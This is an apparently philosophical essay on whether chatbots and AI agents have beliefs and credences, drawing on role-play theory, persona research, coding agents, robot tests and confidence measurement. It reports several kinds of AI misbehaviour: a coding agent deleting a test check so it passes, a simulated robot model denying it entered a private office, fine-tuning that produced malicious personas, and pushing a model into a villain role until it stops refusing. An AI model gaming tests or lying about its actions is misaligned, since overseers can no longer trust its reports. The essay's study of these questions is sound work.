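If the guesser then asks whether people eat with the object, a person who had thought of a whisk would have to say no. The chatbot has no object to consult, so if its answers follow the same probabilities, it will say yes 80% of the time. A yes rules out the whisk and raises the probability of the spoon to 0.625 (0.5/0.8) and that of the fork to 0.375. The chatbot's answers gradually determine its object, which a person would have chosen at the start.

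When someone says "I've thought of something", we assume the words reflect one settled state that will guide what they say next. Smolin and Wilder similarly assumed that a model's responses to a case reflected one credence, though that credence shifted with the reasoning the model happened to write. In the game, the chatbot's answers don't come from a settled state, though they look as if they do. When the program generates the last reply again from the same transcript and weights, it can name a different object, so the transcript and weights hadn't already determined the object.

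Networks can settle some things in advance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude wrote the first word, its network contained a state representing "rabbit", which steered the line towards that ending. A chatbot could also write down an object in hidden notes at the start of the game, and then it would have something to be right or wrong about.

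A chatbot's factual answers don't usually vary like this either. If we ask for the capital of France ten times, we will get Paris every time. Shanahan and colleagues use this difference to separate three kinds of falsehood. A chatbot that is making something up will say different things when we regenerate its reply. One whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will say every time that France, the 2018 winners, are the champions. A chatbot playing a crooked car dealer may also tell any one buyer a consistent story, but its lies will depend on what the buyer knows. It will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and vice versa.

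### Playing someone who knows

Even when the chatbot always answers France, Shanahan and colleagues deny that it literally believes this. They say it is playing a knowledgeable and truthful character who would believe it from the standpoint of 2018. Similarly, Romeo takes poison because he believes that Juliet is dead, but the actor playing him doesn't believe it. We can use the character's beliefs to predict what comes next without attributing them to the performer. Shanahan later said that the role-play framing allows us to use human terms "with a degree of impunity".

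Hidden text like BOT's first sets up the chatbot's character, and each exchange adds to it. If the transcript starts to resemble a love triangle, the likely continuation may be the words of a rejected lover. A chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied one scripted character beforehand. At any point, many characters fit what it has said so far, just as several objects fit the answers in twenty questions. Shanahan and colleagues hold that it is "role-play all the way down", with no true self behind the characters.

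Role play explains some otherwise baffling statements. In 2025 Anthropic had a copy of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small vending business in its offices. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* recounts that Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person to arrange restocking, and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. Shopkeepers in stories and emails wear clothes and go places, so a model playing a shopkeeper is likely to say such things.

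A person who wrongly believes they are wearing a jacket may act on that belief by reaching for its pocket. Claudius had no body, so its remark about the blazer could affect only its later remarks. A statement that a product was out of stock could also have led it to order more, because it was running a shop. We therefore have much less reason to ascribe to it a belief about the blazer than one about the stock, although it would have expressed both in the same confident tone.

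### Does a part need a player?

Shevlin objects that ordinary role play involves a player who has real beliefs and intentions. An improvising actor's character sounds distressed because the actor intends it to. If nobody behind a chatbot's character believes or intends anything, we need some other explanation of why its behaviour makes sense.

A sceptic could compare the chatbot to the Surrealists' game of "exquisite corpse", where each player adds to a text or drawing after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can be striking and intelligible even though nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits base models, which tend to drift between voices and personalities. It suits trained assistants less, because they keep a fairly steady character while they take in new information, search the web and work with other systems. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about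 base models, and allowed that the distinction between the performer and its characters might start to break down after reinforcement learning.

Steadiness alone doesn't show that there is a believer, since a recorded announcement is steadier than any chatbot. The demands of the role matter more. An actor can play an angry man without being angry, or a doctor in a scripted drama without knowing any medicine. But nobody could improvise the part of a doctor who answers every medical question correctly without getting the answers from somewhere. So role play can explain away the claim about the blazer far more easily than thousands of right answers about geography, even if the information behind those answers falls short of belief.

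### The chat game

Frankish attributes real beliefs to the player, but hardly any desires. In an informal test, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then answered that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that Sally, who wanted to visit the town where Balzac was married, should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. The pattern was not perfect, since ChatGPT answered Paris in another trial.

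To explain ChatGPT's answers, we must also attribute a desire to it, but Frankish sees no reason to suppose that it wanted to inform him. People want to communicate because they have needs they can't meet without others' help, and a language model has no needs. He compares it to a chess computer, which doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time. We can predict the computer's moves by supposing only that it wants to play chess.

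According to Frankish, a chatbot plays what he calls the chat game. A single player receives text from an unknown source and must reply as a cooperative person would, giving enough information and being truthful, relevant and clear. ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play this game and believed that naming the town was a good move. It believed this because it believed that Balzac was married there and that this fact was relevant. On this view, the system has millions of beliefs and one desire, to play the game, plus any lesser desires that serve it.

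Someone who thinks a model's states are only about text could say that ChatGPT's belief was about which sentences count as good moves. Frankish replies that the two descriptions would probably predict the same answers, so an interpretationist would then have no reason to treat them as competing. A representationalist would want to know which description fits the network's internal states.

The account works best for a system that only converses. Frankish says we ascribe many desires to people because what they say fits into a much larger pattern of behaviour. Supposing that Claudius wants to play the chat game does little to help us predict how it would set its prices. Goldstein and Lederman, whose definition of belief Smolin and Wilder quoted, ascribe more desires to a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants to be helpful,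 honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals its prompt gives it.

### Weights, machines and conversations

If a chatbot has beliefs, something must hold them. Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that her sister has moved to Perth, and later asks when to ring her. The chatbot allows for the time difference. Its weights supplied Perth's time zone, but they did not change when Ana mentioned her sister, and they are also producing replies for Ben, who has never heard of Ana's sister. So the weights might hold a belief about Perth's time zone, but not the belief that Ana's sister lives there.

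The philosopher David Chalmers denies that the thing we talk to is the model itself. Beckmann and Butlin report his reasons: a model is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much between conversations to fit one set of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Lederman agree with the last point.

The machines that run the model are real, but they don't correspond one-to-one with conversations. A company may process Ana's first message in New York and her second in Texas, and each machine handles many users at once. If the New York machine believed that her sister was in Perth, that machine would play no part in the later reply that used this belief.

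A more promising candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines do the calculations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which machines around the world maintain but a customer can rely on as a single thing. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise describes what we talk to as a virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory. He ascribes only "quasi-beliefs" to it, which require only that we can interpret its behaviour as showing belief.

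Chalmers thinks this entity can survive a change of model mid-conversation, as long as the new model receives the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin would instead count two minds, one after the other, because of how attention works. As a network processes each token, it stores intermediate results that later tokens draw on. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate streams of information from earlier tokens. A different model can't use these stored results, so it has to reread the transcript and compute its own. If a new model took over after Claude had written "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit".

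This seems right about the rhyme, which existed only as a plan inside the first model. It is less convincing about Ana's sister, because the new model can read the same message and use it in the same way. A person who takes over a colleague's case from written notes will pick up many of the colleague's beliefs but few of their unspoken plans. Whether a belief or plan survives a change of model may therefore depend on whether anyone has written it down.

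Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, takes the difficulty further. Developers could switch between two models at every token, and Congdon would still expect a coherent reply. If each switch created a new believer, no believer would last longer than a token. Congdon thinks we should not infer that one thing persists just because the text is coherent.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary chatbots because he thinks a shared transcript and similar weights connect the steps of a conversation too weakly. Keeling and Street (2026) call this illusionism about characters, because it treats the character as something the user projects onto the system. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the stored results carry far more than the transcript does, including states that work like beliefs and intentions. They concede that companies often discard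 these results when moving a conversation to another machine and rebuild them from the transcript, but rebuilding them with the same weights produces almost exactly the same states.

### The persona

Many people have written to Chalmers to say that a new being emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. They often give it a name, such as Aura, and say it has its own beliefs and projects. These users mean a particular character, or persona, rather than the weights or every conversation with the model.

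Some recent experiments suggest that personas correspond to something inside networks. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to give violent and deceptive advice on unrelated subjects. Other researchers traced such changes to persona vectors, directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Adding activity along the malicious direction made a model behave badly, and subtracting it suppressed the bad behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on code can't have taught the model malicious opinions about medicine or politics, so the network must already have been able to produce them, and the training made it more likely to do so.

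In 2026, Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 kinds of character, from analyst to ghost, and compared the networks' average activity for each character. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, while it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from characters that resemble a helpful assistant, such as a teacher or a librarian, to stranger ones, such as a demon.

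The researchers then tested how firmly a model stays at the assistant's end. In one conversation, the user kept asking Qwen 3 32B to attend to its own experience but never told it to play another part. The model's activity drifted steadily away from the assistant's end, and it began to claim that it was conscious. These claims stopped when the researchers pushed the activity back each time it fell below a set level. Ududec and colleagues found that once a conversation had drawn a model into a malicious persona, the model was hard to bring back.

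Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments of their own on the same conversation with Qwen 3 32B. In one, they moved the stored results from the model's earlier replies about 15% along the assistant direction, without changing the transcript. They asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 for the assistant to 9 for Aura. So the model keeps up a persona partly by attending to its own past activity as well as to the words.

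In the other experiment, however, holding the model near the assistant's end while it wrote made almost no difference to its activity while it read the user's messages. The persona seems to be active only during replies, or as Beckmann and Butlin put it, "the persona speaks but the model listens". But they prefer to say that the persona persists between replies because the model is ready to return to it, much as we still have a belief when we're thinking about something else.

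They draw two possible views of the believer from this evidence. The first is that the believer is a stretch of a single conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two believers. The second is that it is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears. On this view, a user who lost her account and coaxed Aura out of the same model again would have found the same Aura, though one with no memory of her. The second view is awkward because, if two users gave Aura conflicting news, one believer would hold contradictory beliefs in two conversations and could never compare them.

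Both views face a familiar objection, that a new persona may be only a change of character. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and rude after an iron rod passed through his brain, but most people think he was still the same person. Gage kept his memories, and a chatbot's new persona can likewise use everything from earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Gage also kept his body, which a chatbot doesn't have, and that a persona's beliefs and values fit together better than those of a conversation that has contained several personas. But it is still uncertain whether personas have natural boundaries or shade into one another. Much of the evidence comes from fairly small models, and only one study has mapped a wide range of characters.

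### A new belief or another part?

If we tell a chatbot to act as a villain, it will immediately contradict much of what it said before. Congdon concludes that states so easy to reverse are predictions about a context, and that it is unhelpful to call them beliefs or even quasi-beliefs. On Frankish's account, however, a request for fiction changes the rules of the chat game by suspending the requirement to tell the truth, so a chatbot can make different moves while its beliefs stay the same.

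Some prompts are harder to classify. Suppose one user asks a chatbot to play a tour guide who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and another shows it a convincing news report that the government has just moved the capital there. In both cases, the chatbot says the capital is Sydney. Smith and colleagues point out that a prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes, and the model may then be honest even when it contradicts what it says elsewhere. They also think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone.

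We could look for a difference by asking for something outside the scene. If each user says they need to deliver a document to the national parliament tomorrow, the chatbot playing the tour guide should step out of character and send them to Canberra, while the chatbot that has accepted the news report should still say Sydney. The models that dropped a prompted claim when Slocum and colleagues challenged them behaved as we would expect if they had been playing along. But people also drop a claim they have just heard from a single source, so this doesn't show that the models never believed it.

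Evidence from inside networks is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin report that Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. The models played them convincingly, but their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. Training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations much more. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true from false claims could depend on the persona. These results may be compatible if some roles change a model more deeply than others. For example, an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but it stops refusing when researchers push the model further into the role.

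When a chatbot plays a role only shallowly, we can say that the assistant's beliefs have stayed the same, because it still uses them when something outside the scene depends on them. When the whole persona changes, whether a belief has changed depends on what we count as the believer. If the believer is the conversation, it has changed its mind, perhaps without evidence. If it is the persona, one believer has replaced another, and neither has changed its mind. A base model has no usual character to return to, so there may be nothing that settles whether a new prompt has changed its beliefs or only given it another role.

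## Systems that can look and check

If we ask someone whether the pot on the stove is full of water, they can walk over and look. A chatbot that handles only text can't check for itself, whichever character it is playing, though it can ask us to check or say that people don't usually heat an empty pot. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations in which a person finds something out like this, and then acts and speaks differently.

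We need the word "belief" partly to explain what people do when they have the facts wrong. Suppose Maya is about to drop pasta into an empty pot. She is acting as if it had water in it, and the pot's actual state can't explain that, so we say she believes there is water in it. When she looks, she finds that the belief was false and replaces it, so she turns on the tap and tells us she forgot to fill the pot.

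The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that belief also needs a second person. When Maya looks at the pot, a chain of causes runs from the pot, through the light it reflects, to the cells at the back of her eyes. Her reaction alone doesn't settle which link in this chain her thought is about. If Tom is looking too, and each of them responds both to the pot and to the other's response, the pot is where their two chains meet. Davidson called this triangulation. It also gives Maya and Tom a use for the idea of error. If she says the pot is full and he says it is empty, at least one of them is wrong, so how things seem to someone can differ from how they are. Davidson held that having beliefs requires grasping this difference, and that only creatures with language can grasp it.

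This implies that a dog has no beliefs about where its dinner is, which few dog owners would accept. Shanahan doesn't go that far, since he also applies the word "belief" to other animals. A text-only chatbot has language, which a dog lacks, but it can't go to the pot to check as a dog can.

Shanahan considers a series of systems that add abilities to a language model. With each added ability, we need fewer caveats when we talk about a system's beliefs.

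### Reference works and photographs

A chatbot that can search an encyclopedia can compare its answers with a source outside its own weights. If Alice doubted what BOT said about Burundi, BOT could look it up and perhaps change its answer. Shanahan thinks this makes the word "belief" a little less misleading. In 2022 mainly research systems worked this way, but web search is now an ordinary feature of chatbots.

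A search result is still only testimony. Both accurate and false search results could sway the models that Slocum and colleagues tested, and when two websites disagree, a chatbot can do little except look for a third. Most of us also rely on testimony for the geography of central Africa, but we can check whether the pot on our own stove is full by looking in it.

Vision-language models take in images as well as text, so they might be able to check a claim against a photograph. Some chatbot apps now also accept live video from a phone. Shanahan worries that these models learn which words tend to accompany which images, so a word may not relate to the right thing in the picture. A model that outputs "This is a picture of a dog" may be responding to a kennel.

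Suppose that 50 of 100 training photographs show a dog beside a kennel, with captions that mention a dog, and the other 50 show neither. A model that says "dog" whenever it detects a kennel will be right about all 100, and so will a model that detects dogs. Only new kinds of pictures will distinguish them. The kennel detector will miss a dog on a beach and report a dog when it is shown an empty kennel. Truth probes trained without negated sentences failed for a similar reason.

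When a model is shown a photograph of a real dog, the dog is one of the causes of the model's output, because it reflected some of the light that made the picture. Shanahan's description of the problem as correlation without causation is therefore not quite right for this case. A kennel in the photograph is also a cause, so we need to find out which of them the word "dog" depends on. We can test this by removing the dog from the scene and leaving the kennel. Training on more varied pictures makes a model less likely to rely on the kennel, though it may still rely on subtler cues.

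Davidson's second speaker would help here. If the model says "dog" and the user replies that it is only a kennel, they are starting to settle what the word refers to. Shanahan imagines a system that makes guesses about images, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and then trains its network not to repeat the false ones. He thinks talk of belief would be less problematic for such a system. In an ordinary chatbot, the correction lasts only for the rest of the conversation.

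A person who mistakes a kennel for a dog in poor light can also walk round and look from the other side, but a model given one photograph has only the view that somebody else chose.

### A test that fails

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, changing them and running programs. For example, a copy shop's website might be meant to take 10% off orders of £1 or more, but charge a customer full price for ten copies at 10p each. The owner asks an agent to fix the fault and supplies a test that places the same order and checks for the discount.

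1. The agent opens the code and finds that it gives the discount only if the total is more than 1. It writes that an order of exactly £1 misses out, and predicts that changing "more than" to "at least" will make the test pass.
2. It makes the change and runs the test. The test fails, because the program still charges full price.
3. The agent reopens the file and confirms that the change is there. It then adds a line that prints the total, which comes out as 0.9999999999999999.
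4. The agent drops its plan. The program stores 0.1 in binary, where it has no exact form, and adding it ten times with rounding gives slightly less than 1. The agent rewrites the code to count in whole pence, so that the total is 100, and the test passes.
5. It searches the shop's other files for prices in pounds, and corrects the same fault in the rule for free delivery.

This is much like what happened in Maya's kitchen. To explain why the agent expected its first change to work, we have to mention the total it took the order to have, because the real total was below 1 and can't explain that expectation. The agent then got a result it had not predicted, looked for the cause and did something different. The result came from running the program, so it didn't depend on what anybody thought or on which words were likely. In the last step, the agent used what it had learned on a problem that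 nobody had mentioned. Smolin and Wilder's prompts never required this.

A sceptic could reply that the agent is only continuing a familiar story, because in its training data the words "test failed" usually come before an attempt to investigate. That would be a good explanation if the agent did much the same after every failure, which we can check by varying the cause. If the printed total had been exactly 1, the agent should have suspected the test or the discount calculation. If the test had failed because a server was down, the agent should have kept its change and tried again later. If it responds appropriately in each case, we have to mention what it has found out to predict what it will do.

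An agent might also make the test pass by deleting the line that checks for the discount. This wouldn't be evidence against the agent having beliefs, because an agent needs an accurate idea of what a test checks to cheat on it deliberately.

### Robot bodies

Shanahan's example of a language model with a body was SayCan, a Google system from 2022 that carried out household requests. Its language model rated how useful each of a limited set of actions would be. A separate module used the robot's sensors to rate how feasible each action was. The system multiplied the two ratings, and the robot took the action with the highest result. Suppose someone spills a drink. The language model rates "find a sponge" 0.6 and "find a towel" 0.3, but no sponge is in sight, so the other module rates the sponge 0.1 and the towel 0.9. The combined ratings are 0.06 for the sponge and 0.27 for the towel, so the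 robot goes for the towel.

If the robot announced that it could get us a towel and then did so, we might say it knew that a towel was there. Shanahan expected a wise engineer to hesitate to say so, especially if the robot could perform only a few simple actions in a carefully controlled room. It is also hard to say which part of SayCan would have known. The language model could talk about towels, but only a separate module, which couldn't talk, detected whether one was there.

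Later systems combined the two parts. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the change to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. RT-2 was a language model that also took in images, and Google trained it to produce a robot's actions directly.

By late 2026, general-purpose models could control a simulated humanoid robot by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test with a robot that had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, then attempted it ten times in scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

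Every model walked the simulated robot to its goal on every attempt at the navigation task, so a simulated robot can move to a given place. Handling objects was harder. In 90 attempts, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

The abacus task is the most similar to the pot of water. The robot has to add a given number to the one already on the abacus, so the model must read the beads before working out which ones to move. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded all ten times.

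Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second among robot controllers, ahead of systems designed for the purpose, but adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. Failing at joint control needn't count against their having beliefs, since Maya doesn't work out how to move each muscle when she walks to the stove. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that such agents are also slow between commands, which would matter if the pot were about to boil over.

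Physical robots are also starting to work on production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's new model for controlling robots from language and images. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, by the journalist 宋 (2026), describes a trial of it on Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the whole job while another moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not disclose the number of attempts, so it is hard to know how reliable that figure is.

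A high success rate alone is not evidence of belief. Factory arms have welded car bodies for decades by repeating fixed movements, and they would repeat those movements even if the car were missing. We learn more from what a robot does when something goes wrong, such as whether it detects that it has dropped a bracket.

Some evidence of this kind comes from the simulated contest RoboColiseum, described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. When researchers withheld feedback on how far a movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. In another test, the complete system put a block into a box in all four layouts tested. Without a record of its earlier steps, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt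 to place it. These tests are small, but they suggest that the systems use what they find out as long as it remains available to them.

A model that can look at its surroundings can still misread them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A model disposed to say that toddlers shouldn't have knives can still hand one over if it misjudges its situation. The tests were designed to bring out failures, so these rates do not show how often such failures would happen in a real home.

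In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. In Shanahan's scene with the pot, the person comes back and reports what they saw, but here the model seems to have found something out and then reported the opposite. If so, the denial is a reason to ascribe a belief to it, because lying means saying something other than what one takes to be true. It is also a reason not to rely on the model's own reports to learn what it believes.

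### Words before pots

Shanahan's objection to BOT was that it could not check its answers. A coding agent can now check its answers about a program, and a robot can check its answers about an abacus, at least when it can see and reach what it needs to. This fits Shanahan's view, since the ladder allows for such systems. But these systems gain the ability to act late in their development, and Pezzulo and colleagues note that they typically spend much less time acting for themselves than they spent in the training that came before.

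In the RoboColiseum tests, according to 新智元, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both arms. The model needed the word "handles" to do this, whereas a child has usually picked up many things by their handles before she can say the word.

Having a body doesn't necessarily give a system the kind of learning that Sutton thinks language models lack, either. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that someone performs a task hundreds of times by operating a robot remotely, and a model then learns the task from the recordings. Some robots have learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter this way without any sense of force.

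Learning words before encountering the things they describe seems to matter mainly because of what a system may have missed along the way. Maya may have read about artichokes years before she cooked one, and that doesn't weaken her belief that there is one in front of her, but by then she had handled plenty of other vegetables. If Maya believes the pot is full, she also expects it to be heavy, to spill if she tilts it and to take a while to boil. A robot may correctly say the pot is full without expecting all of this, but we can test each expectation separately.

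### How long a finding lasts

Suppose a robot looks into the pot, sees that it is full and tells us. Its weights normally stay fixed, so it will have no trace of this in a new session unless someone has saved a record. In the test by Artificial Analysis, a model kept only the notes and code it had written during practice. Each of the ten scored attempts started from a fresh copy of those files, so a model could not use anything it had discovered in an earlier scored attempt.

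This hardly matters for whether the pot is full. Maya's belief about that shouldn't last long either, since somebody may empty it. But she will also remember that this pot has a loose handle, and next week she will pick it up more carefully. A robot can keep a lesson like that only if the system stores it or engineers train it into the weights. Engineers already do such training. 宋 reports that, according to the head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, a few weeks of further training improved performance considerably, with little lost in the move to the real production line. But people ran that training, whereas Maya learned about the handle by using the pot.

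In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a written note can be part of what someone believes. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, just as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he opens the notebook, because he always carries it and trusts it.

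If a program loads a robot's notes at the start of every session, and the robot relies on them without being told to, the notes play much the same role as Otto's notebook. We could then say the robot still believes the pot has a loose handle, although the network alone has no record of it. The believer would be the network together with its files. Anyone who edited the files could change what it believed without showing it any evidence, just as someone could change Otto's beliefs by altering his notebook while he slept.

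## Is "the model believes" literal or figurative?

Clark and Chalmers meant it literally when they said that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street. Research on language models often includes sentences like "the model is 80% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", and it is harder to tell whether these are meant literally. The researcher could be describing a state of mind or using a convenient phrase for some numbers.

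Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers generally mean such sentences literally. Whether the sentences are true, and whether anyone could find out, are separate questions. Chemists once meant it literally when they said, wrongly, that burning wood gives off phlogiston.

### What "80% confident" means

"The model believes" looks like a description of the model, and researchers support such claims with measurements, which suggests that they think there is something to measure. Keeling and Street take this as a reason to read the phrase literally unless another reading is better, and they consider two alternatives.

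One reading is that the sentence reports the probability of a token. This fits statements about a model's confidence in which token comes next. But researchers also ascribe to models confidence about films and diseases, and Keeling and Street see no easy way to translate those statements into statements about tokens.

Researchers seem to think that a model's confidence is something other than the result of any one method of measuring it. A common method is to give the model the prompt "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or false?" and take the probability of "True" as its confidence. If "80% confident" were simply a name for this number, the method could never measure the model's confidence badly. Researchers do worry about measuring it badly, and they compare methods with one another.

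On the other reading, the sentence means only that we can get a useful figure of 80% from the model. Engineers want such figures so that a chatbot can warn users when it may be wrong. The figures serve that purpose if answers rated 80% are right about 80% of the time, wherever the figures come from. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers say they want honest models, which report their own uncertainty faithfully. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, for example, warned that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry would make little sense if the model had no real confidence to report.

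Keeling and Street's evidence about what researchers mean comes from a handful of papers, and some of it sounds more cautious. One group wrote that token probabilities "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure". Keeling and Street allow that some researchers may be speaking figuratively.

Economists often use "credence" for a number worked out from someone's choices, without claiming anything about what is in that person's head. Smolin and Wilder's z is close to this. Keeling and Street, however, think researchers who ascribe credences to language models usually mean the same kind of mental state that people have, one that helps to cause behaviour. One paper they quote compares two models to two students who pick the same exam answer but differ in how sure they are.

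### Is it true, and could we tell?

If language models have no credences, or degrees of confidence, every literal statement about how confident they are is false. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a model can explore a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Credences about the layout would explain this, but so might sensitivity to statistical patterns in language. Truth probes do not settle the matter either, because a probe can separate true statements from false ones without having found a scale from doubt to certainty. Smolin and Wilder's later results are better evidence of a scale, since one number per case predicted how readily a model would act at different odds.

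Suppose that models do have credences. Keeling and Street still doubt that the usual methods measure them. If we ask a model how confident it is, the program draws the reply at random from several possible replies, so a single report may be unrepresentative. We could instead ask who directed the film 100 times and count the answers. But the count depends on the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. The probability of each answer is

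p(answer) = e^(x/T) / (the sum of e^(x/T) over all answers)

where x is the score the network gives the answer and T is the temperature. Treat each name as one token, and suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model answers "Fincher" 80% of the time and "Tarantino" 20%. The odds are 4 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares them, to 16 to 1, and "Fincher" now comes up 94% of the time. Raising it to 2 reduces them to their square root, 2 to 1, or 67%. The model has not learned or forgotten anything about films.

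Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the tokens rather than only the most likely ones. This removes the distortion, but they see no established reason why the frequency of a model's answer should reflect a credence.

A third method reads the confidence directly from the network's probabilities. Suppose we ask "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.15 and "Probably" 0.12. The remaining 0.03 goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Keeling and Street discuss three rules for turning such numbers into a credence:

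| Rule | Credence |
|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 60% |
| Add the probabilities of "Yes" and its synonyms | 70% |
| Divide that sum by the total for all yes and no answers | 82% |

Measuring a model's confidence in a claim about a film by the probability of "Yes" alone ignores other ways of agreeing. Adding the probabilities of synonyms includes those, but any probability given to an irrelevant word like "triangle" still lowers the measured confidence. Dividing by the total probability of the yes and no answers removes "triangle", but it also removes "probably", which does express an attitude to the claim. It is unclear how to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 60% chance of saying "yes". Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

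These are good objections to treating any one of the numbers as the model's credence, but weaker objections to using the numbers as evidence of it. A doctor's answers about a patient may also vary with how we ask, and we can still estimate her opinion from many of them, much as Smolin and Wilder did with 16 prompts. But we lack an account of how a credence inside the network would produce the answers.

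### Shorthand and make-believe

Even if most researchers mean "the model believes" literally, perhaps they should use it only as shorthand. A biologist can say that a wing is designed for flight and, if challenged, explain natural selection. Someone who calls a model confident might likewise mean something about its outputs that would take a paragraph to spell out.

If "the model believes" is shorthand, it is difficult to say what the longer version would be. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that chatbots have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) object to the shorthand reading because speakers lack a more precise way to talk and because of how they retract what they have said. Someone who says it is three o'clock when it is two minutes past will give the exact time if pressed, but a user who says that ChatGPT understood a question often has nothing more exact to say. A researcher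 may be able to replace "80% confident" with "it answered 'Fincher' in 80 of 100 samples". The shorthand reading therefore fits what some researchers say better than what most users say.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, compares talk about chatbots to make-believe. Children imagine that a doll is a baby, and adults also use make-believe to learn about real things. If someone tells us that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. On Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because Siri's output has no literal meaning, but we still learn from it when the film starts. Mallory is mainly concerned with what chatbots say, but we could extend the idea to confidence. On hearing "The model is 80% confident", we would imagine someone who is fairly sure, and so learn how far to trust an answer.

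Mallory's best case is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary watched him write it for months, yet asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional. Mallory argues that if she had really believed the program was an intelligent being, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was absorbed in it as people are in a play, and wanted privacy. This seems a sensible way to judge what she believed, since a belief usually has effects beyond one conversation.

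Mallory infers that most of us are engaged in make-believe, because the alternative would be mass delusion. This overlooks the possibilities that some of what people say about chatbots is true and that many people have no settled view. Mallory also accepts that some users really are deluded, and that someone arguing with a bot on Twitter would be right to deny playing a game. Cappelen and Dever object that pretence involves a freedom that chatbot users lack. Make-believe fits research even less well. People who call Italy a boot don't run experiments to find out whether it is one, but researchers do test whether a model's stated confidence matches anything else about it.

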